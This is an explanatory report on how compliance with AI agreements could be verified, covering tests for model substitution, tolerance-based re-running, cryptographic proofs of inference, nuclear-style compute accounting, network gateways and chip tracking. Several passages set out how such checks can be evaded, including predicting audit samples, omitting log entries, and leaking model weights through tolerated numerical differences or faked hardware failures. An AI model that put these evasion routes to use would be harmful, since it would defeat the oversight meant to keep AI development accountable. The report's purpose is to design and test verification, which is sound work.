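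A provider that swaps models only some of the time is harder to catch, because honest providers also differ from one another. They set different temperatures (which control how randomly tokens are chosen), add default instructions and penalise repetition. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) set the alarm threshold high enough to allow for these differences. At that threshold, an adapted version of the two-sample test failed completely to detect a service that sent 10 per cent of 200 requests to another model.

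Their own method measures how surprising each answer would be if the declared model had written it. The surprise *s* of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the declared model gives it. If *H* is the surprise to expect on average at that point and *σ*² is its variance, the score of the whole answer is

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*².

The auditor finds the temperature that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero. This accounts for most honest variation. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3. The threshold allows five to eight such answers in 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

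On 26 honest endpoints, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. It detected 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for under 16 cents in fees. It did badly on long answers from one substitute, the previous version of the same model running on its developer's own platform. Even when that substitute wrote a quarter of the answers, the test caught it at most 7 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent substitution, only two answers in 200 would come from the wrong model on average, too few to cross the threshold by themselves.

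Under an agreement, the testers could store a set of reference answers on the day they approved the model and later compare the public service's answers with them. This would suit the two-sample test, which needs no weights, whereas Mei and colleagues have to run the declared model to compute their scores. Either method would test only the public service, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider may recognise test questions.

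### Why the same request can give different numbers

Re-running a request on a trusted machine would be a simpler check if the machine always gave the same result. Results can vary because computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

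An AI chip splits long sums into parts and then combines them. How it does this depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of chips sharing the model. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that it also depends on how many users' requests the chip is processing together, because the software picks the fastest order for each batch size. These variations change the results only slightly, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a slight change can alter which one the model produces, and the rest of the text then continues from a different token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model received the same input 1,000 times with random choice switched off and produced 80 different texts.

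One solution is to remove the variation. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service in which every honest re-run gives a bit-for-bit identical output, so checking whether two outputs match can settle a dispute. According to *Vosti* (2026), the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, have brought related modes into production. However, *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two programs can each be perfectly repeatable and still produce different outputs from each other. A verifier who relied on exact equality would therefore need the same type of chip and the same software as the company, and the company would have to give up some freedom to tune its service for speed.

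### Re-running requests within a tolerance

Alternatively, the verifier can accept small differences and set a limit on their size. The trusted machine processes the question and the recorded answer together, and the verifier checks at each position whether the approved model would have behaved as the record shows. Because the machine always follows the recorded text, an early change of word can't affect the rest of the comparison. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this is also three to five times faster than generating the answer again, since the chip can process all the tokens at once.

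*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares values from inside the model. As the company's service writes an answer, it saves the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, compressed into 258 bytes. Rounding affects large values least. The verifier recomputes the values and counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, and two further limits apply to the finer digits.

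The researchers chose these limits after measuring honest runs on different chips and software. The worst of these runs had 28 mismatches. Adding hidden instructions to the prompt produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. With gaps that wide, the method made no errors in their tests. It also needs little storage. The records take about eight bytes per token, so a service that wrote a billion tokens a day would store 8 GB of records a day.

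Smaller changes to a model are harder to detect. The gap between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model was narrow, and Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning, which can undo safety training, to be difficult to catch. The record also shows only that the approved model processed the text, which another model might have generated.

Karvonen and colleagues close that last gap by using the random choices as evidence. A computer generates "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and anyone with the seed can reproduce them. In the most common procedure, the program takes the model's score ℓ for each possible token, adds a random number *g* multiplied by the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier repeats this with the same seed, finds the winning token *v*, and compares its total with that of the token *c* in the company's record:

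*δ* = (ℓᵥ + *Tg*ᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + *Tg*꜀).

*δ* is zero if the two tokens are the same, which happened more than 98 per cent of the time in honest runs. If rounding changed which of two nearly tied tokens was picked, *δ* is small. A large value means the approved model would have been very unlikely to pick the recorded token. The verifier averages *δ* over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs on several types of hardware.

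For the most difficult of the three models tested, which has 30 billion weights, 300 tokens were enough to expose a 4-bit version. A batch from that version had a higher average than one from the declared model more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits, took 3,000 to 10,000 tokens to detect reliably with false alarms held to 1 per cent. If the service also saves compressed values from inside the model, two tokens are enough to detect the 4-bit version and about 16 to detect the subtler change.

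Someone still has to decide what counts as the same model. One honest implementation of the 30-billion-weight model differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit change did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main baseline. The parties to a treaty would need to agree on a tolerance in advance. If it were too strict, honest operators who use unusual software would be accused of cheating, and if it were too loose, a slightly altered model could pass.

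In November 2025, the same researchers checked five public services offering a small Llama model, using about half a million tokens from each. Two were close to the precision they advertised, and three diverged further. At least two of those three used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A mismatch like this is a reason to ask the operator what it changed.

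Customers can run such checks only on models with published weights. For a secret model, Baker and colleagues suggest small "trusted clusters", groups of chips that both sides guard. The company would load its weights there, the cluster would re-run logged requests, and the verifier would learn whether they passed. Nobody has built one for this purpose, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round such checks until the research they list has progressed substantially. The log would also contain users' private conversations. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that inspecting individual requests raises more serious privacy problems than inspecting training runs.

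### How many requests to check

If the company answers 100 million requests a day, no one will re-run them all, and a fairly small sample can reveal a good deal. Let *f* be the share of answers that come from an undeclared model and *n* the number of answers checked. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of answers come from an undeclared model, checking 300 answers gives about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of them, as in the example of scanning chips for alterations. The chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, and it hardly depends on the size of the log. At 300 tokens each, the answers come to 90,000 tokens. Computing them would cost less than a dollar at typical prices of a few dollars per million tokens, far less than the trusted cluster and the people guarding it.

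For the same 95 per cent chance, the verifier needs 29 checks if the share is 10 per cent, about 3,000 if it is 0.1 per cent, and 3 million if it is one in a million. Sampling is therefore good at catching a company that routinely runs an undeclared model, but close to useless against one that uses a forbidden model for a handful of dangerous requests.

The formula also assumes that every check gives the right result. If a check detects the wrong model only half the time, the 95 per cent chance of detection falls to 78 per cent. Missed detections are a problem for methods that average over thousands of tokens, because a single answer may have only a few hundred, and pooling many answers dilutes the 1 per cent that came from the other model. If a check also wrongly flags one in 100 answers from the declared model, an honest company will collect three flags in 300 checks on average, against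 about six for a company that substitutes 1 per cent of its answers, so a single flag would be little evidence of substitution. To have less than a 5 per cent chance of any false flag among 300 answers, the verifier needs a false-alarm rate of no more than roughly one in 6,000.

The sample has to be random. If the company can predict which requests the verifier will check, it can use the approved model for those, and the chance of detection drops to zero however many requests are checked. A sample can also be poor even if the company doesn't manipulate it. Suppose one of the company's 100 machines runs the undeclared model, and the verifier takes all 300 answers from one machine picked at random. The chance of finding the undeclared model is then 1 per cent, not 95, because the other 299 answers add almost nothing to the first.

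In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) have the operator commit to its complete record, for example by handing over a hash, before anyone draws the sample, so that nobody can rewrite the record to suit the selection. They found that the selection could be manipulated within milliseconds if it depended only on the operator's own record. They therefore want the random numbers to come from an outside source, after an independent service has registered exactly one record for each request. A company that withdraws a request after seeing the selection must not get a new draw.

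The log has to be complete. If the company leaves out every answer from the undeclared model, no number of checks will detect it. If it leaves out half of them, the chance of detection with 300 checks falls from 95 to 78 per cent. Re-running logged requests can't reveal missing answers, so the verifier also has to account for all the computing at the site.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets the verifier check an answer without rerunning the model. The company first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights in the way a hash does. It then proves that the committed weights, applied to a given question with a given random seed, produce exactly the answer it gave. Some systems use zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing beyond the truth of that statement, so the verifier learns nothing else about the weights.

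It may seem odd that checking can take less work than computing. Lim and Yong mention a method from 1977 that shows how. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the company claims that multiplying *W* by *X* gives *Y*, and each table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. By the ordinary method, repeating the multiplication takes a trillion small multiplications. Instead, the verifier can choose a random column of 10,000 numbers, *r*, and test whether

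*Yr* = *W*(*Xr*).

This check takes about 300 million operations, and a wrong *Y* almost always fails it. The verifier needs *W* to run the check, so it can't be used if *W* is secret. Modern proof systems use related ideas to check arithmetic on numbers hidden behind a commitment, including steps other than multiplication.

Producing such a proof takes the company much longer than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388.3 seconds to prove one pass through a model of 7 billion weights. Proving has since become much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, at a cost of 6.4 cents. This was still 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. The verifier must download a proof of about 135 MB and needs 19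 seconds to check it on an ordinary processor core. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. Solberg reports that it proved answers from a Llama model with about 400 billion weights, about 16 billion of which are used for each token. It ran at around 111 tokens per second on one H100, or about two and a half hours per million tokens. By default, each proof confirms only the one token that follows a stretch of text and does not check random sampling. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts the system's proving time per chip at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary service needs to process the same text.

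Proving every answer, at 50 times the computing needed to generate it, would take the company 50 chips for every chip serving users. Proving a random 1 per cent of answers would still increase its computing by half. But a verifier could have just the 300 answers from the sampling example proved for about $19 at Sable's price.

Both systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the rounding that makes re-runs differ also prevents an exact proof. In Sable, with random choice switched off, the whole-number version of one model picked the same next token as the ordinary version 86.3 per cent of the time. For FlashProve, the two versions disagreed at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. If they disagree at 7 per cent of positions, and the positions are treated as independent, a 20-token answer has less than a one in four chance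 of matching throughout. An honest company therefore can't serve the ordinary model and prove the whole-number version. It would have to serve the whole-number version, which the testers would need to approve. The loss of quality may be tolerable, since Solberg measured a drop of less than two percentage points for two newer models on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

Song tries to avoid this by proving the computation the service performed, within a tolerance for rounding. The proof covers only randomly chosen pieces of each computation. At the default settings, just under half the computation behind an answer could be wrong without the proof failing. Song considers that enough to catch crude cost-cutting, such as switching to a cheaper model. Tightening the limit to a tenth raises the number of pieces from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work by about 6.6. The main complete test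 took 450 seconds on a model of only 0.6 billion weights. Part of the argument that this faster version hides the weights is still unproven.

When only some pieces of a computation are proved, the chance of catching a false one depends on how many are sampled. Lim and Yong divided one run of a 70-billion-weight model into 163 pieces. In 21 minutes, they proved the first, the last and three others chosen at random. A single false piece among the 161 between the first and last had a 1.9 per cent chance of being selected, so the verifier would need 160 separate audits of the same fault for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also uses sampling. Its method commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and the verifier checks a sampled path through it in about 12 milliseconds, but the proof includes the weights along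 that path.

Song explains that even a complete proof shows only that the company has a correct computation for the answer, not which chip performed it. The company could attach valid proofs to every public answer and run something else in the same building without proofs. A signed report from the chip could tie the computation to particular hardware, but the verifier would then have to trust the chip.

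### How the checks compare

| | Statistical test | Re-running requests | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the verifier needs** | Answers from the service, plus reference answers or the weights | The log, the seeds for some methods, and a trusted machine holding the weights | A commitment to the approved weights and a proof from the company |
| **Cost** | Under a dollar in fees per audit | One fast pass over each sampled answer, plus the trusted machine | About 40 to 90 times the original computing for each answer fully proved |
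| **Maturity** | Researchers have used it on commercial services | Tested on public models; no trusted cluster exists for a treaty | Prototypes, the largest for a model of 400 billion weights |
| **What it leaves unproved** | Private use, occasional substitution and the cause of a mismatch | Anything missing from the log, and changes smaller than the tolerance | Answers without proofs, and other work on the same chips |

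A domestic regulator could start with the first two, at least for models with published weights. A treaty between rivals would be harder to verify. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use, and found that 15 already rely on technology in commercial production, but that none was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

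## Accounting for all the computing at a site

A nuclear plant's records, like the company's log of requests, could be accurate about everything they list and still leave something out. Inspectors therefore check that the material that came in, minus what went out, equals what is still there. If it does, nobody can have removed any material without also falsifying a figure that an inspector can check.

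### The nuclear material balance

The IAEA calls each area for which a plant operator keeps separate accounts a material balance area. For the period between two stocktakings, usually about a year, the operator calculates the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

Suppose a plutonium plant starts a period with 500 kg, receives 120 kg and ships 110 kg. According to the books, it should have 510 kg. The staff measure what is there and find 507 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for.

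Inspectors first compare the missing 3 kg with the measurement error. In a store of fuel assemblies, which staff can count one by one, MUF should be zero, and any other figure means somebody has made a mistake or taken something. In a plant that processes powder or liquid, the IAEA expects some difference, because no measurement is exact. If the combined error has a standard deviation of 1.2 kg, 3 kg is 2.5 standard deviations. With normally distributed errors, a plant that had lost nothing would show an apparent loss at least this large in only about one balance out of 160, so inspectors would want an explanation.

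They also compare the missing 3 kg with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material with which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which allows for material lost during manufacture. The missing 3 kg is hard to blame on measurement error, but it is less than half of 8 kg, so it is probably too little for a weapon.

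A 3 kg shortfall could still be part of a larger theft, so the agency also adds up MUF over several periods. If the plant lost 3 kg in each of three periods, the total would be 9 kg, more than a significant quantity. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation of their sum would be only 2.1 kg (1.2 × √3), so the evidence for a real loss would be much stronger than after the first period.

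Accountancy works less well in large plants. The IAEA expects an error of about 0.2 per cent when a uranium enrichment plant closes its balance, 0.5 per cent for a plutonium fuel factory and 1 per cent for a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel. If the extraction plant handled 1,000 kg of plutonium in a period, 1 per cent would be 10 kg, so a significant quantity could go missing without exceeding the expected error. Shorter balance periods reduce the amount that the error could hide in each one, and seals and cameras provide evidence that doesn't depend on weighing.

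The agency also needs to know how quickly it must notice a loss, so it estimates each material's conversion time, which is the time needed to turn it into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors need to check materials with shorter conversion times more often.

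### What a data centre could balance

A balance of model weights would be useless, because anyone can make a perfect copy without reducing the stock. Proposals for AI therefore count the chips, or the computing they do.

Chips, like nuclear fuel assemblies, can be counted one by one. If a data centre starts a quarter with 10,000 chips, receives 400 and sends 150 away for repair or scrap, it should have 10,250. If inspectors find 10,246, four are missing, and measurement error can't be the reason. The most likely explanation may be a clerical mistake, but somebody still has to find the mistake in the records.

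Computing is harder to account for because nobody can store it. An hour of chip time is gone once it passes, whether or not the chip was busy, so there is no opening or closing stock to measure. The verifier instead has to compare the computing the chips did during a period with the computing the declared jobs needed. An inspector who doubts the figure for March can't measure it again in April.

| | Nuclear material | Chips | Computing |
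|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit** | Kilograms | Chips | Arithmetic operations |
| **Difference expected at an honest site** | Zero for countable items, a small error for powders and liquids | Zero | Depends on how well the verifier can estimate the work done |
| **Can an inspector measure it again later?** | Yes | Yes | No, except from records made at the time |
| **Agreed significant quantity** | Yes | No | No |

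### How compute accounting works

Baker and colleagues call this comparison compute accounting. In their version, a trusted cluster checks that the company has described its jobs accurately. Sensors such as power meters separately estimate how much computing the whole site did. The computing for the declared jobs has to add up to that total.

Take a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the top speed of an H100. In 30 days they could do at most

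10,000 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 operations.

No real job keeps every chip at its peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose the declared jobs would have used 40 per cent of the peak, and the power readings are consistent with anything from 40 to 45 per cent. The difference of five percentage points is 1.3 × 10^24 operations, so the verifier can't rule out that much undeclared work, though the company may have done none.

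The unexplained operations equal what 500 chips could do at full speed in the month, or 1,250 chips at 40 per cent of their peak. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so the unexplained operations would be enough to train a 70-billion-weight model on about 3 trillion tokens.

Small amounts add up, as they do with plutonium. If an agreement limited training a model to 10^25 operations, a company that used the full margin every month would reach the limit in eight months. The verifier's position improves with time only if its errors are random. Independent monthly errors of this size would partly cancel, totaling about 4.5 × 10^24 operations over a year. If the power readings were always wrong in the same direction, the total would be about 1.6 × 10^25.

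Size is a problem here too, because an owner with 20 such data centres could have unexplained computing equal to the total at one site. To reduce the unexplained amount at a single site to 10^23 operations a month, the verifier would need an error of less than 0.4 percentage points, about the precision of the accounts at a plutonium fuel factory.

Nobody has shown how precise compute accounting can be. The main calculation is to predict, from a job and a description of the cluster, how efficiently the job should run and how much power it should draw. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. A power meter doesn't count operations, and chips draw power even while they wait. A company could also hide computing by overstating what its declared jobs needed, just as a nuclear operator could hide a loss of material by overstating shipments. The verifier therefore needs its own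 estimate of how much computing each job requires.

Cankaya wants to narrow the gap with more detailed evidence. Re-running a sample of jobs exactly can show how the company divided the work among its chips and how many requests each chip handled at once, and so how busy the chips were. A simulation of the hardware could then compare the time and memory these jobs needed with what the site produced, such as the number of tokens. He expects other researchers to publish work on this soon.

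Memory is easier to account for than computing, because each machine has a fixed amount. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example fills 140 GB of the 160 GB on two chips. The remaining 20 GB cannot hold a second copy, even the 35 GB compressed version. To check that no memory is free, a verifier can fill it with random data and then request randomly chosen pieces by a deadline. A machine that had stored some of the data elsewhere would take longer to answer. According to Cankaya, filling the main memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours. The engineering company Amodo Design has run initial experiments on wiping memory this way.

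Such a test applies only to the moment the verifier runs it, and it interrupts the company's service. Cankaya also knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's by response time. The difference should be measurable, since a server takes about a tenth of a microsecond to read its own memory and one or two microseconds to fetch data from a neighbour.

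Chips could also record their own computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the guarantee processors in its flexHEG design add up the work done across many chips. The processors could then sign a statement that training a model took fewer operations than an agreed limit, without revealing the exact number. They could also certify that nobody had ever trained a model above the limit on a particular set of chips. This would replace an estimate from power readings with a count, but only on chips that have the new hardware.

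### Why there is no agreed significant quantity

An unexplained 1.3 × 10^24 operations is hard to judge because no agreement defines how much would be dangerous. The 8 kg figure for plutonium is based on physics and experience of making weapons, neither of which changes quickly. The computing needed for a dangerous AI model depends on the training method, and methods improve, so a limit that was sensible in one year could be far too high a few years later. *How to Catch a GPU* treats this falling requirement as the central difficulty for enforcement, because it would let more people break an agreement using equipment that is easier to hide.

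Computing is also only an indirect measure of danger. Scher and Thiergart explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that an agreement would ideally restrict dangerous AI directly, perhaps by having an international body approve a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They use limits on training compute instead because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to base an agreement on safety cases. Baker and colleagues point out that even perfect verification of a limit would not show that the limit addresses the danger.

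Different violations would also need different thresholds. Training a leading model takes far more computing than running a finished one for a few harmful purposes. Cankaya asks what scale of evasion would matter, and whether a cheat would need several secret training runs to defeat an agreement to slow AI development. He asks the same about inference and about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but he gives no figures.

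AI also has no good counterpart to conversion time. Turning stolen plutonium into a weapon takes days or months, in which inspectors can notice. A forbidden model is ready to use when its training ends, so inspectors would have to detect the violation during the training run, which gets shorter as chips and methods improve.

Negotiators could still choose a number, as long as they treated it as a political judgement and agreed how to revise it. The designers of a verification system would then at least know how accurate their measurements needed to be. At present they can report an error of five percentage points, but they can't say whether that is good enough.

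### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

Cankaya doubts that totals would be enough even if they were accurate. An agreement might allow only approved models or ban certain uses, and the total number of operations can't show whether a site follows either rule. He therefore wants evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model. He is the lead author of one 2026 design that would collect such evidence and the sole author of another. Both record the data that moves in and out of a cluster, on the assumption that secret work is of little use if its results can't leave.

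The design by Cankaya and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, places a "Secure Gateway Device" on every link between the cluster and the outside world. The gateway computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets, the small units in which networks send data, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The company keeps its customers' questions and the model's answers in readable form for as long as the agreement requires. If the company later changes these records, the verifier can detect it because they will no longer match the hashes.

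For example, suppose the gateway computes one hash for every 150 packets and each packet carries one token. A customer's question gets a 120-token answer, and the next question gets a 70-token answer. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier later picks that hash, the company has to send both questions and both answers to a guarded facility. Computers there run the model again, rebuild the 150 packets and check that they give the same hash. A match shows that the company's cluster did the work it declared. If enough hashes match and the declared work would have kept the cluster busy, the network record is another way to account for the cluster's computing, because little capacity was left for anything else.

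Putting more packets behind each hash reduces storage but increases the work needed to check a hash. One hash per packet lets the verifier check a tiny piece of work, but requires storing a huge number of hashes. If a single hash covers a whole month, storage is trivial, but the verifier has to re-run the whole month's work to check it.

The gateway also has to prevent either side from using it to send secret messages. Packets have fields whose values the sender can choose freely, so the gateway overwrites those fields with random numbers. To generate each random number, both sides commit to a number of their own before seeing the other's, and a fixed rule combines the two, so neither side controls the result. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries less information.

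Even hashes can reveal something if the hidden text is short. A language model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so the hash of a single token would give the company's customers almost no privacy. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens in each message or computing each hash over many packets.

They also estimated the storage needed for a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. In the least efficient case, every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging. The company would then have to keep 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, which is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier would store 200 petabytes of hashes, or 1.3 petabytes with one hash per 150 packets. Compression would also reduce the amount the company has to store, so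 storage is unlikely to prevent such a system from being built.

Information hidden in the answers is a more serious problem. As long as re-running a job gives slightly different results, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and those differences can carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. If re-runs matched the original exactly, this leak would shrink towards zero. They estimate that a company could leak only about a thousand bits a day by faking hardware failures.

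The gateway does not stop the company from doing undeclared work inside the building. A secret project might still succeed if its useful result fits into a short message, or if the company is willing to wait while the result leaks out slowly. Cankaya and colleagues therefore expect the verifier to also check how busy the chips are.

### From a record to an audit

Cankaya's MIRI working paper describes a complete system that uses such recorders. Each recorder could surround a group of a few hundred chips instead of a whole data centre. The group would be large enough to run a model on its own, so the very fast connections between its chips would stay inside, and the recorder would handle only the slower traffic that carries questions, answers and files. Training is harder to monitor because thousands of chips constantly exchange data, so the recorder would need to surround the entire training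 cluster or sample its fastest links.

The company would keep the readable data, as in the Oxford design, along with a list of its claims about what the data are. For example, it might list one series of hashes as belonging to an answer and another as belonging to a file download. The verifier would hold the hashes and choose some at random for an audit.

The audit takes place inside the company's building, so that confidential data never leave it. At least three small sets of computers receive the same data, one trusted by the company, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set re-runs the job and checks it against the rules. Their answers must agree before any output is released, and that output is minimal, by default only the hashes that the verifier asked about. If the company can't produce the data behind a hash, it fails the audit.

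Arms control researchers have built simpler devices on this principle. CIVET, for example, analyses radiation measurements from a nuclear warhead and gives inspectors only a yes-or-no result, which protects the warhead's design. An AI audit is much more complicated, because it involves running a large model and perhaps judging what somebody used it for.

No one has built either system. Most of their parts exist in some form, but often for a different purpose.

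| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Copying network traffic** | Commercial equipment; the German stock exchange uses 60 devices to record trading traffic | Proof that it works on the fastest links between AI chips |
| **The hashing gateway** | A software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues at about 39 megabits a second; related devices that run at 100 gigabits a second | A hardware prototype of the whole gateway |
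| **Exact re-running** | A proof of concept by Cankaya on a model with 4 billion weights | A version fast enough for routine audits |
| **Memory checks** | First wiping experiments | A probe that can tell one server's memory from another's |
| **The audit computers** | Devices for warhead inspections | A working set for AI, tested by people trying to break it |

The simulation was thousands of times slower than a large data centre would need. They estimate that 100,000 chips would require about 40 gigabytes (320,000 megabits) a second. They don't regard speed as the main obstacle, since ordinary network equipment already handles such volumes and many gateways could share the work. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

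This would be cheaper than waiting for a new generation of chips, and a demonstration could settle several questions that the papers leave open. A cluster also exchanges software updates, maintenance commands and status reports with the outside world, and Cankaya asks whether it is practical to require a company to explain all of this traffic. If it is not, the verifier will have to accept some unexplained traffic, as the IAEA accepts a small amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) from a plant that handles powder.

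Cankaya expects that companies and governments would accept a system that costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1 per cent. He wants it to be ready for use within weeks or months of an agreement, so somebody would have to develop and test it beforehand.

### Hardware inventories and the rest of the IAEA's toolkit

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) lists 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to assess states and matches them with possible equivalents for AI. She considers how complex each equivalent would be to build, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could be ready. She describes three in detail.

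The easiest measure would be an AI counterpart to the IAEA's database of public information. The IAEA's database collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility. An AI program ranks their relevance, and analysts correct the labels. Krawec rates the feasibility of a similar database about AI as high because independent researchers could build one without permission. She gives a medium rating to voluntary reports by AI developers, who already publish documents describing their models' abilities and risks. States similarly volunteer reports to the IAEA about trade they have no legal obligation to report.

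Nuclear plants send the IAEA an itemised list of all their material, which inspectors use to check the material balance. Krawec imagines a counterpart for data centres, a confidential "hardware inventory report" listing a site's chips, processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems. She thinks the idea is sound but gives it a low rating because no international body exists that could demand or check such reports.

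Her rating therefore concerns institutions, not the difficulty of counting chips. A national government can already require inventories where it has the legal power. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US programme that requires approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report to the export control agency every six months. The programme suggests that the paperwork is manageable. It is not a model for a treaty between equals, because the agency has a small budget and outdated technology, and its rules serve American interests.

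The two of Krawec's three examples that she considers most feasible would contribute least to a compute account. Public information can show that a company is building a data centre, and a voluntary report can state how much computing the company used, but neither can show that the figures account for all the computing. They would be more useful for deciding where to investigate. The IAEA gets much of its confidence from comparing states' reports with inspectors' findings and information from other sources, and Krawec recommends the same approach for AI.

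### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Krawec acknowledges that many people have rejected the idea of an "IAEA for AI" because the technologies and the roles of states differ so much. The objection is particularly strong for accountancy. A kilogram of plutonium that leaves one building has to be somewhere else. Inspectors can also take environmental samples that may reveal nuclear work long after it has ended, whereas training a forbidden model leaves no such trace on a chip. On this view, an AI regime that borrowed the nuclear method would produce balanced accounts that were almost irrelevant to people's fears.

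Cankaya and colleagues concede that computing power has far more mixed uses than material for nuclear weapons. Most of a data centre's work is harmless, so a verifier can't treat computing as suspicious in itself and has to learn what it was used for.

The usual reply is that chips are scarce and easy to count. *How to Catch a GPU* identifies bottlenecks beyond TSMC's dominance in making the processors. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, TSMC also does most of the packaging that joins processors to that memory, and one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could track every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre and, in the worst case, halt production. Secret factories for leading chips are not feasible today because of the size and complexity they would need.

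The reply works for how many chips somebody has. It also limits how much computing can be hidden, since 500 missing chips of the kind in the example can do at most 1.3 × 10^24 operations a month. It doesn't answer the objection about how chips are used, so much depends on the recorders and meters, which nobody has yet tested in a real data centre. The limit will also matter less if dangerous models come to need fewer chips.

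The nuclear comparison is therefore a good guide to counting hardware but a poor guide to measuring what the hardware did. A regime would be wrong to trust an estimate based on electricity meters as much as inspectors trust a closed plutonium balance.

### Chips outside the declaration

Even a perfect account of one site provides no information about undeclared sites, as Iraq's secret nuclear programme showed. *How to Catch a GPU* uses figures from the research organisation Epoch AI to show how much is already known from public sources. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. It had identified which buildings housed the chips for only 15 per cent of the total, although it was looking only for large sites.

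An inspector needs to know where the chips are as well as who owns them. If 1 per cent of the chips were hidden, they would fill 20 data centres the size of the one in the example. Governments would have better information than Epoch AI, including sales records, building permits and intelligence reports, and might be able to find many of the chips whose location is still unknown. If they also tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

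Tracking depends on checking that the chips on the list are the ones in the building. Inspectors can visit in person and compare the serial numbers of a random sample, which Avellar and Grunewald consider among the most effective methods, though expensive and intrusive. They give the same high rating to the untested idea of asking an owner at short notice to send back a particular chip, which an owner who had secretly sold it couldn't do.

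A 2026 US criminal case shows why a list of serial numbers is not enough. Prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the equipment works and look for signs of tampering on its labels. The IAEA lists a similar method, the use of dummy fuel assemblies, among the ways to conceal a diversion of nuclear material.

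Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites because they need distinctive cooling equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably detect facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. They may miss some smaller facilities, which can be confused with many more ordinary buildings. The paper concludes that if the computing needed for a violation keeps falling, the search for hidden sites will fail before the monitoring of declared ones does.

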